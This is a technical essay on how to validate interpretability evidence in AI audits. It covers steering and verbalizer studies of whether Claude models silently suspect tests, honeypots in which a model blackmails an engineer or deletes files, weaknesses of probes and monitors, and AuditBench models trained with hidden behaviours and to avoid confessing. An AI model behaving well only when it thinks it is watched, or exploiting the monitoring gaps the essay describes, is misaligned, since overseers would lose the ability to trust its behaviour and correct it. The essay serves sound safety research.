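- **Search the tool's data.** Auditors who built the probe themselves have its training prompts. If the developer supplied the probe, SAE or verbalizer, they can ask for the data behind it.
- **Test what the data hypothesis predicts.** To test the hypothesis about mistranslated examples, an outsider could write prompts in several languages, translate them into English and count the replies in each language. This requires only the ability to query the model.
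- **Train another model on similar data.** If an open model picks up the same habit from such examples, they are sufficient to produce it there. That doesn't show that the audited model ever saw any.
- **Recover traces of the data from the model.** In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that simple interpretability techniques can reveal the fine-tuning data of some models trained on synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. These models had learned from documents planted for an experiment, so the methods may work less well on ordinary training data.
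- **Have the developer run the search.** The auditor writes the queries, with decoys mixed in, and the developer returns the number of matches and a sample of them. The auditor still has to trust that the developer searched everything.

The report should then name the data that nobody searched and the explanation that therefore remains possible. For the office case, it might read: "We balanced the probe's training prompts for length, template and company names. We had no access to the model's training data, so the model may have remembered this scenario from published material instead of recognising it as a test." If the developer ran a search, the report should give the queries, the number of matches for the real hypothesis and for the decoys, and the training stages searched. Marks and colleagues, for example, built a model whose planted documents were in the pretraining data, so a report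 on a model like theirs could accurately state "no matches in the fine-tuning data" but not "no matches in the training data".

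## Claims that a model suspects a test without saying so

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. Some audit reports claim that a model suspected such a test without saying so.

An auditor can raise the possibility that a model suspects a test without making a claim about the model's internals. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's researchers went further and looked for signs of suspicion in the model's internals.

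### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model never misbehaved in 100 honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In more than 80% of them, however, it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion.

The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared how strongly its features activated in an early version and in the final model. Several of the features that strengthened most on tests of misalignment had labels that suggest staging: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the honeypots, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the increase there could not have come from the model's remarks about tests.

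None of these four features is labelled "this is a test", and a feature for fiction should also respond to novels. The researchers also picked the four from longer lists. On scenarios about financial crime, the feature that grew most was for sexual roleplay, and one for colons in JSON, a data format, came fourth. Picking the interesting features is a sensible way to form a hypothesis but not to test it.

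Anthropic tested this by steering the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four above and one labelled "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.

| Condition | Misaligned actions on 100 honeypots |
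|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | 0 |
| Steered away from random SAE features (ten tried) | 0 |
| Steered away from the chosen directions (14 tried) | At most 8–9, mostly 0 or 1–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, unsteered | About 11 |

All 14 directions reduced the model's remarks about tests, and the random features reduced them less. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour didn't come from simply disturbing the model. But ten controls without misbehaviour are compatible with about a quarter of all random features causing some, by the same arithmetic as for ten planted behaviours. The controls also matched the SAE features in length, but not the four prompt differences. One of those four produced the card's most vivid example, in which the steered model deletes incriminating files. The researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand to maximise the visible effects without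 making the model incoherent.

The effect also depended on the test. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on the financial-crime scenarios. Steering had a larger effect on an earlier version of the model. Anthropic concludes from this that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests and partly on real improvement.

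The researchers consider another explanation, that a direction might combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour. They find this unlikely because neither their prompt pairs nor the examples that activate their features refer to good or bad conduct. This argument is more convincing for the prompt pairs than for the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", which also makes the model more likely to write "fraud". Several of the honeypots invite the model to falsify records or destroy evidence. Suppressing the feature might make the model less alert to fraud, and so more likely to take part in it, without changing whether it suspects a test. Suppressing this feature had some of the strongest effects in the company's longer, multi-turn audits.

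The card also examines the unedited model, which matters because steering can change behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, though they did better than chance. If unstated suspicion of a test kept this model honest, the features captured little of that suspicion.

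Another possible explanation is that the features grew because Sonnet 4.5 had become familiar with prompts resembling honeypots. Anthropic disclosed in its card for the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, that it had trained Sonnet 4.5 on such prompts. It did not train Opus 4.5 on them, and the same kind of steering reduced that model's remarks about tests but had little effect on its misbehaviour.

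Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeats the experiment with better controls. The researchers derived their random control directions from pairs of similar sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing a direction for "test awareness" moderately increased misbehaviour in an early version of the model, mostly by making it more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Sentences about trains control for the effect of steering in general, but not for the effect of suppressing concepts such as fraud or danger. A pair that contrasts an honest accountant with a dishonest one would test whether suppressing the concept of fraud also increases misbehaviour.

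Steering can work when test recognition controls a behaviour. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model organism to behave differently during evaluations, then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. This makes the method credible, but it can't show which concept Anthropic's directions encode in Sonnet 4.5.

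### Natural language autoencoders

Steering requires the auditor to choose a direction in advance. The verbalizer that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Anthropic does not. They call the verbalizer and its reconstructor together a natural language autoencoder (NLA). If h is an activation, z the description that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) the activation that the reconstructor builds from that description, training minimises

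L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is also used for SAEs. The FVE was about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage of training, which used summaries written by another model. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions still don't account for 20–40% of the variance.

A high FVE doesn't show that the descriptions are true. Suppose the verbalizer and the reconstructor both swapped the meanings of "test" and "real user". The verbalizer would write "real user" for activations from tests, the reconstructor would turn the phrase back into the right activation, and L would be the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify that the descriptions are true, because reconstruction does not depend on the convention that gives words their meanings.

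Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by changing the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points reduced the FVE only slightly, so little of the information depends on the verbalizer's exact wording. But this test would miss swapped meanings, because a French translation of "real user" keeps the error. Such a crude swap is unlikely, since both networks start as copies of a model that can already use English. A subtler drift, such as writing "evaluation" for anything that resembles an exam, would be easier to miss.

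### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. To study them, they had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare claims about the input with the input itself. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE rose.

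Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to check a single claim.

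These patterns all come from claims about the text, which a reader can check against the text itself, whereas nobody can look up whether the model suspected a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that researchers can know the truth about a model organism, because they can plant a hidden objective in it, but have no such knowledge of a production model. "This is a safety evaluation" may be a broad theme that recurs at many tokens, which counts in its favour, but the evidence that such themes are more reliable comes from claims about the text.

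In one experiment, Denamganaï used a question about the model's processing with a known answer, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but monitors who read the verbalizer's descriptions recovered little of it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also tests whether NLAs can show that a hint misled a model or that a model made something up without saying so. All the scores improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made the auditing scores worse. Bazzani and Mossing also developed extensions that reduce the number of false claims.

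### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description matches something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one.

At one token in the formula, the verbalizer described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and had the reconstructor build an activation from each version. They took the difference between the two activations, averaged it over five descriptions, and used the result, Δ, to steer the model at that token:

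h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖.

The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, and all its answers were numbers. The edit included no mention of odd numbers or any particular answer, so it can't have worked just by making certain words more likely. That explanation is more plausible for an earlier experiment on rhymes, where the edit inserted "mouse" into the description and the model then wrote about a mouse.

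A random vector is a weak control, as the experiments with scrambled labels showed. A stricter control would change a different word in the same description. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that it does not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Because the result is about rewards, an auditor would need another experiment to test the claim about suspicion. They could change "test" to "real user" in descriptions from the blackmail scenario and count how often the model commits blackmail.

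### Raising and lowering the suspicion

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make it more or less suspicious. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any token's description indicated a test. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

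| Manipulation | Result | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with ordinary use | More than 5% of transcripts flagged on 10 of 16 tests, 4% on ordinary coding | Tests are recognisable from their text |
| Steer towards or away from "being tested" | Flags rise or fall accordingly | The verbalizer describes the direction that the researchers added |
| Rewrite the tests to look realistic | Flags equal or fewer on all 11 tests, often within the noise | The new text contains fewer signs of a test |

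On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model itself never mentioned being tested. The claim predicts all three results, and a verbalizer that ignored the subject of testing would have failed. But each result can also be explained without the model suspecting anything, and the first and third have the same alternative explanation.

The figure for ordinary coding comes from 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 14%. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor, but the true false alarm rate could be more than three times as high. A flag rate of 10% on a test therefore can't be clearly distinguished from the rate on ordinary coding. With 50 transcripts per test, the method would have to flag about ten, or 20%, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

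Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which makes them hard negatives. The verbalizer may have correctly described that topic, which the grader then counted as suspicion.

The grader's examples have the same problem. It counted the phrases "GPQA-style question" and "swebench task format", which both name well-known benchmarks, as awareness. But a model could recognise that a question resembles a benchmark question and still think a student had asked it. "Awareness" then covers anything from recognising a style to suspecting a test.

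Flagging a transcript because of any one of its 50 descriptions also magnifies small errors. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the method would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. At 1% per description, it would flag 39%. Text that sounds slightly more like an exam could therefore greatly increase the share flagged. The researchers caution that the method's rates are useful only for comparisons and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure.

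The blackmail test comes closest to providing known positives, because the model sometimes said it suspected a test. The model voiced suspicion in more of these transcripts than the verbalizer flagged. Sampling explains part of the gap, since a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a response thousands of tokens long. But the verbalizer's descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the model had no suspicion just because the verbalizer didn't flag any.

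The audit of Claude Mythos Preview avoided the rule of one in 50 by reading a fixed token, the colon that precedes each of the model's turns. Anthropic first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. Of the remaining audit turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The method flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding, or 0.3%. That difference is too large to be chance, even allowing for turns that come from the same conversation. But ordinary coding is an easy comparison for scenarios about shutdown and nuclear material, and Anthropic notes that spurious flags could be more common in high-stakes use.

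The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, which was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The card's four examples are cases where both gave a strong signal, so the examples show the methods at their best. In one, a user asks about adding a beneficiary to an account in a way that hints at suicide. The model responds as if to a person in distress, while the verbalizer's output describes an AI safety test.

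Elsewhere in the card, the verbalizer's output described the model as thinking about how a grader would score it. The researchers found no SAE feature for graders and suggested that their SAE might be too small to have one. That is possible, since SAEs miss many features. But the researchers would surely have counted a matching feature as support, so its absence should count a little against the claim. They also say they did not test whether the supposed thoughts about a grader affected the output.

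### Rebuilding the text and guessing

A verbalizer is itself a language model that can reason. If an activation contains enough information about the input, the verbalizer can work out roughly what the text said and then judge it independently. This is called text inversion. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 began as a copy of Opus 4.6. If it recovered "engineer", "affair" and "shutdown", it could recognise a staged test whether or not the audited model had done so.

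Jakkli and colleagues (2026) drew attention to the problem in activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions about an activation. An oracle may rebuild the audited model's input text from the activation and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a major frustration in evaluating oracles, since any model that knew the text could give the same answers. Wrong answers can sometimes reveal the rebuilding. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers copied from the question, such as "secret", from those copied from the audited model's input, such as "password". The second kind suggests that the oracle is rebuilding the text.

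The most thorough test is by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They gave one model the activations for a text and another copy only the text, then asked both the same factual questions:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbalizer (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
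| The text alone, no activations | 64% | 68% |

A verbalizer's accuracy on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that it reads anything beyond the input. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations and had another model answer the questions from the rebuilt text. This two-step method did about as well as the trained verbalizer on most questions.

They then trained a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food, and had a verbalizer without that training answer questions about those people from the model's activations. The verbalizer got every question wrong, but the activations may not have contained the answers. On a similar dataset with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right only 18–38% of the time.

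The reverse experiment is more worrying for audits. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the model whose activations it read, on facts about the invented people. The verbalizer still answered correctly in 12–50% of cases, depending on the question and the method. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since there were few possible answers and Patchscopes allows several attempts. The rest must have come from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

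These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and methods older than NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to expect less guessing from an NLA. It receives no question that could suggest an answer, and it sees only one activation, which gives it less to reason from than the whole text would. It also cannot copy a long input in full, because its descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find descriptions that quoted sentences from the input. They also concede that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain.

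Experiments on models trained to conceal a word are strong evidence that text inversion is not the whole explanation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of each of four open models, each version to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave all three versions the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and had an existing NLA describe the activations.

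Where the three versions' text was identical, the descriptions named a version's own word at 12–25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only rebuilt the text would have produced the same descriptions for all three. The NLA had also not been trained on these versions, so the word must have come from their activations.

It is essential to check how often a hidden word also appears in descriptions of versions that are hiding other words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran this check on a larger set of hidden words. Wrong words were rare, except for generic ones. In one model family, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of versions that were hiding something else. Without that comparison, the verbalizer would seem unusually good at finding "book". A verbalizer trained by an AI company could similarly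 tend to produce "evaluation" for any formal exchange with an assistant.

Tests with concealed words show that an NLA can read something that isn't in the text, but they don't show that it did so in the blackmail scenario. The text of that scenario contains plenty of evidence of staging, so the NLA could give the same description by guessing from the text as by reading the model correctly. An auditor could distinguish the two by giving a copy of the model only the text up to the same token and asking it for the same kind of description. The NLA's flags would count as evidence only where they went beyond the copy's. A better test would give the same input to two models with different beliefs, one of which could be trained, for example, on documents that present such scenarios as real incidents.

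Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, address guessing differently. Their method first rebuilds the input text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text, so a reader can see where an error arose. It recovered the gist of the input up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. But the method is trained only to reproduce the input, so it isn't suited to finding a suspicion that the input doesn't mention.

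### Probes that respond to formatting

Several studies have used probes in place of verbalizers and reported that models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. Their tests are mostly benchmark questions and their ordinary prompts are mostly chats, so a probe can succeed by detecting multiple-choice options. Devbunova separated the two in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting real user requests as benchmark questions and adding conversational prompts from a dialogue dataset as informal tests. The first row gives the results for a probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats:

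| Share classified as a test | Benchmark questions | Informal tests | Ordinary chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Training on all four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe detected formatting. Rewriting the chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it, so it was responding to the template rather than the style. This was not apparent from its near-perfect score on the original data.

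Devbunova interprets the second row as a sign that a probe can learn the real concept when format no longer reveals the answer. That may be too generous, because the second probe could have learned to recognise the datasets. The informal tests all came from one dataset and the chats from another, and the probe trained on examples of both. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, though a probe for the general concept might be expected to recognise some. The experiment covers one fairly small model and does not establish whether that model has such a concept.

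A probe's direction also depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. The tasks inside the prompts were identical. Two directions built from the same pair of announcements but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

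Two earlier studies differed on whether such signals grow or shrink as models get larger. Noël could produce either result in four Qwen2.5 models by changing the announcements. The correlation between model size and score was +0.94 with one pair of announcements and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Even a direction built to contain no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two groups of test items differ so much on the surface.

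These were small models, and Noël presents the result as a criticism of the measurement, not as evidence that models can't recognise tests. The criticism still applies to audits, because each of the four prompt differences in the Sonnet 4.5 study came from a single pair of short texts, and another wording might have given quite different directions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated sets of paired prompts automatically, which is an improvement if the wording varies enough.

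Larger models may rely less on format to recognize a test, as *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports. Following earlier work, the paper sorts the reasons models give for suspecting a test into four kinds: the format of the task, artificial names and inputs, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. Only the last is close to what most readers would call suspicion. An auditor who reports "evaluation awareness" should say which of the four the evidence supports.

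### What an audit can say

The steering experiments bear on a use claim and the verbalizer on a presence and label claim, so each needs its own verdict.

| Test | Suspicion improves behaviour (steering) | The model silently suspects a test (verbalizer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Passed, with few controls | No published comparison with a text-only reader on these transcripts |
| Rewording the input | Not reported for the honeypots | Flags fell or held steady on realistic rewrites, which also removed signs of a test |
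| Rewording the description | Does not apply | Passed |
| Ordinary negatives | Not reported as a test of the labels | Passed on coding: 4% of transcripts, later 0.3% of turns |
| Hard negatives | Not reported | Failed on two conversations about designing evaluations |
| Known positives | Passed in a model organism | Missed some suspicion that the model had voiced |
| Causal intervention | Passed on some tests, no effect on others | Passed for a reward, in one fragile setting |
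| Effect belongs to the named variable | Unsettled: fiction and fraud remain possible | Unsettled |
| Training data | Unsettled: the model had trained on similar prompts | Effect of the verbalizer's first training data not studied carefully |

A model may well suspect a test without saying so in some cases. A model that says most honeypots are tests clearly has the concept of a test, and it would be odd if it never applied that concept silently. But this argument rests on the model's behaviour, and the evidence from its internals doesn't yet identify the transcripts in which this happened.

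The strongest wording the steering study supports is roughly: "Suppressing directions associated with fiction, fakery and testing raised misaligned actions from 0 to as many as 9 in 100 staged scenarios. Ten random features had no such effect. The model's good behaviour in these scenarios may depend partly on recognising them as staged."

An audit report could state the verbalizer result this way: "Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned testing more often in several of our evaluations than in ordinary coding, including evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. We have not ruled out that the verbalizer inferred this from the text, and we can't say whether the model believed it was being tested."

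## Which combinations of tests catch false claims

Most false claims have faced only one or two of these tests. The table lists 16 claims that researchers have refuted or seriously undermined and shows how each did on the tests. It leaves out unsettled claims, such as the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well because it suspects it is being tested.

"Caught" means the test counted against the claim, and "missed" means the claim passed. A dash means no reported result. Verdicts in brackets are inferences from how the test works.

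| Claim | Random baseline | Paraphrase | Negative inputs | Intervention | Intervention with scrambled-label control | Data search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation shows what an image classifier relied on | caught | – | – | – | – | – |
| A probe's accuracy shows that BERT learned to represent sentiment | caught | – | – | – | – | – |
| A feature in a model with random weights stands for authority | caught | (caught) | (caught) | – | – | – |
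| A BERT neuron stands for questions about songs | caught | (missed) | caught | – | – | – |
| A probe trained on plain statements detects truth | (missed) | (missed) | caught | – | – | – |
| GPT-4's labels describe what GPT-2 XL's neurons do | – | – | caught | caught | – | – |
| Features that separate reasoning from web text stand for reasoning | – | caught | caught | – | – | – |
| A probe trained on benchmarks and chats detects tests | – | missed | caught | – | – | (caught) |
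| A direction in one GPT-2 MLP carries the order of names | caught | missed | – | missed | – | – |
| A model with random weights carries out the algorithm for the name task | caught | – | – | missed | – | – |
| A direction for the expert's cue drives Llama-3.2-3B's explanation | missed | – | – | missed | caught | – |
| Copied activations carry the cue into the explanation | – | – | – | missed | caught | – |
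| An SAE read a planted objective from the model alone | – | – | – | – | – | caught |
| A silent "starts with S" feature means the model lacks the first letter of "short" | – | – | (missed) | caught | – | – |
| A component plays no part if ablating it changes nothing | – | – | – | missed | – | – |
| A verbalizer's right answers show that it reads more than the text | – | (missed) | – | – | – | – |

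Here, "paraphrase" means only rewording that keeps both the claimed property and the format. Negated statements, text from another corpus, and ordinary requests written as benchmark questions lack that property, so they count as negative inputs. The control for the copied activations was a run with a different cue, which serves the same purpose as scrambled labels.

The random baseline caught six of the 16 claims, and negative inputs caught five. Together they caught ten, more than any other pair. Adding the intervention with a scrambled-label control makes the best set of three, which caught 12. Ordinary interventions and data searches add one claim each, and paraphrase adds none. These counts include only tests that someone ran.

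These counts partly reflect how researchers discovered that the claims were false. Researchers who run random baselines will find claims that fail them, and two of the claims are about models with random weights, which that baseline was bound to catch. The misses are better evidence because a different test exposed those claims. An ordinary intervention missed five of the seven false claims it was tried on, and paraphrase missed two of three. Because 63 of the table's 96 cells are empty, we can rank the tests only roughly.

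Testing on held-out data as well would not have caught the false claims that the interventions missed. Sutter and colleagues report that their non-linear mappings between random networks and algorithms also worked on unseen test data, and the GPT-2 direction worked on new names and sentence templates.

None of the six tests caught the last two claims. To catch them, an auditor can ablate the idle component while holding later components fixed, and compare the verbalizer with a model that sees only the text. Some other errors also need their own tests. Comparing a feature with its neighbours can show that its label fits many features equally well, and trying new kinds of input can show that a simplified account of a mechanism holds only on familiar data. No test can separate two properties that occur together in every input.

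### Studies that compare tests

A short search found no study that runs these six tests on one common set of true and false claims. The closest is *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026). They collected ten systems with agreed explanations, including a gas, a processor chip and a small transformer compiled from a program, so that its algorithm is known. They made invalid versions of the explanations and tried more than 30 metrics on both the agreed and the invalid ones. The metrics did not include paraphrase, scrambled labels or searches of training data.

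Only metrics based on interventions reliably told valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if the experimenter also intervened on the parts that the explanation calls irrelevant. Their own metric, the causal abstraction error, is

error = average over interventions of the distance between the output the explanation predicts and the system's actual output.

Suppose a system is explained as y = x, but it computes y = x XOR u, where u is 0 on every natural input. The explanation has an error of 0 when the experimenter only observes the system, and also when they intervene on x alone. If they also set u to 0 or 1 at random, the explanation is wrong whenever u is 1, so its error is 0.5.

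The full metric detected subtle errors like this one in all six experiments. Without the interventions on supposedly irrelevant parts, it missed two of the six, and interchange intervention accuracy, the measure from the dispute over GPT-2, missed four. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but detecting rare errors takes more. When an explanation was wrong on one input in ℓ, the predicted number of interventions was about 2.5ℓ, or about 2,500 for an explanation that fails on one input in 1,000.

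A test this strict rejects y = x in the example, even though y = x is right about everything the system does in ordinary use. An auditor who claims to have the complete mechanism should want that result, but one who claims only to explain what the model did in one scenario may not. Méloux and colleagues also found that the extra interventions made the valid explanation look worse in one of the six experiments.

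Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, show what strict tests can cost. They put six circuits through three tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each do better than the other about equally often.
- **Independence:** after the experimenter removes the circuit, the performance of what is left has no statistical relation to the full model's.
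- **Minimality:** the circuit has no connection that makes no difference.

Two of the circuits came from compiled transformers, so they were known to be correct, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, one passed two tests, one passed one, and the circuits for the task with Mary and John and for picking a later year passed none. Yet those two were more faithful to GPT-2 than random circuits containing 90% of its connections.

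Those two circuits are probably incomplete descriptions of something real, with some unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the first and 50% in the second with little loss. An auditor who required all three tests would have rejected both claims, although the weaker claim that these components contribute much of the behavior may be true. The study also gives another reason to distrust a large ablation effect. For both circuits, replacing the activations of the entire model did less damage than replacing those of the circuit alone.

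Two sound methods can also disagree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on the same name task in which each combination of method and metric found a different set of attention heads, and none found the full circuit.

### The arithmetic of several tests

Nobody has measured how often true and false claims pass the six tests, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a false claim passes each test with probability 0.3 and a true claim with probability 0.9. If the tests are independent, a false claim passes all k tests with probability 0.3ᵏ and a true claim with probability 0.9ᵏ. With four tests, about 0.8% of false claims and 66% of true ones pass them all.

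For an auditor with 200 candidate claims, of which 10 are true, this gives:

| Tests required | False claims that pass | True claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 9.0 | 14% |
| 2 | 17.1 | 8.1 | 32% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 59% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 81% |

The auditor could instead accept any claim that passes at least three of the four tests. This rule accepts 95% of the true claims and 8.4% of the false ones. Of the accepted claims, 37% are true. The looser rule suits alarming claims, but a reassuring claim should have to pass all four tests.

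The gain depends on independence. If the four tests always fail on the same claims, the last three add nothing, and 57 false claims still pass. Partial dependence does nearly as much harm. Suppose 20% of false claims rest on a shortcut that gets them through every test, and the other 80% pass each test with probability 0.125. Each test alone still passes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

of the false claims, so a study of any single test would see no difference. But all four together pass

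0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ ≈ 0.2.

That means 38 of the 190 false claims survive instead of 1.5. If the true claims still pass the tests independently, only 15% of the surviving claims are true, about the same as after one test, and the auditor has rejected more than a third of the true claims.

### Tests that share a weakness

The most common weakness that tests share is the dataset. If every staged prompt in an audit uses an invented company name and no ordinary prompt does, a feature that tracks invented names can outperform both the random-weight and scrambled-label baselines, stay active when the prompts are paraphrased, and stay inactive on the negatives. The auditor can then report four passes that all depend on one decision about how to write the prompts.

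Intervening on the same prompts is only a partly independent test, because a feature for fiction may also affect the model's behaviour. Searching the probe's training prompts for shortcuts is a more independent test, because it involves neither the model nor its activations.

Tests can also share assumptions that come from language models. In many studies, one model writes the label, another writes the paraphrases and negatives, and a third grades the result. If all three treat the concept "test" as meaning one with multiple-choice questions, no input will contradict that assumption. Oikarinen and colleagues point out a related bias in evaluations that generate new inputs for a label. These evaluations don't mark the concept in texts that contain it but weren't generated to, so they favour labels that are too specific.

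An auditor can measure how much two tests overlap by running both on claims known to be false. If 30 of 100 such claims pass each test and the tests are independent, about nine should pass both. If 25 pass both, the second test catches only five of the 30 that passed the first.

### Controls that can't pass a true claim

A failed test is evidence against a claim only if a true claim would have passed. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six cases in which the measurement was at fault, all from one research programme on how models refuse requests and represent morality. In two of them, the random baseline was useless.

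One baseline used random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations, which is normally a stricter control than purely random ones. In a Qwen model, however, a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance. Nearly every random direction therefore pointed along that coordinate, and the 95th percentile of the similarity between two of them was 0.995. Two related directions would have needed an even higher similarity to stand out. In an OLMo model without such a coordinate, the same percentile was 0.26.

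The participation ratio gives a warning of this. If the λ's are the variances along the independent directions of variation,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

Four equal variances give a participation ratio (PR) of 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.06, because almost all of the variation lies along one direction. The PR was about 1.0 in the Qwen model. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raised the PR to 39 and made the baseline usable again.

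In the other case, the test measured how much of a direction lies within a subspace that represents moral content. At the token where the OLMo model decides whether to refuse, directions already known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, but the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. The test could not detect known positives at that token, so a low score for any other direction was uninformative. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recommends trying every measurement on known positives first. Each of the six failures appeared in only one or two of four models, so it is unclear how common they are elsewhere.

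### Success rates on planted behaviours

Model organisms offer another way to score auditing methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training on either chats that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, for 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

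An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat plus sampling of the user's turn, with a second model writing prompts | 53.2% |
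| Chat plus prefilled answers, with a second model writing prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference when models had learned the behaviour from chats, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points when models had the stronger training against confession. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the current best, so newer agents may make better use of the same tools.

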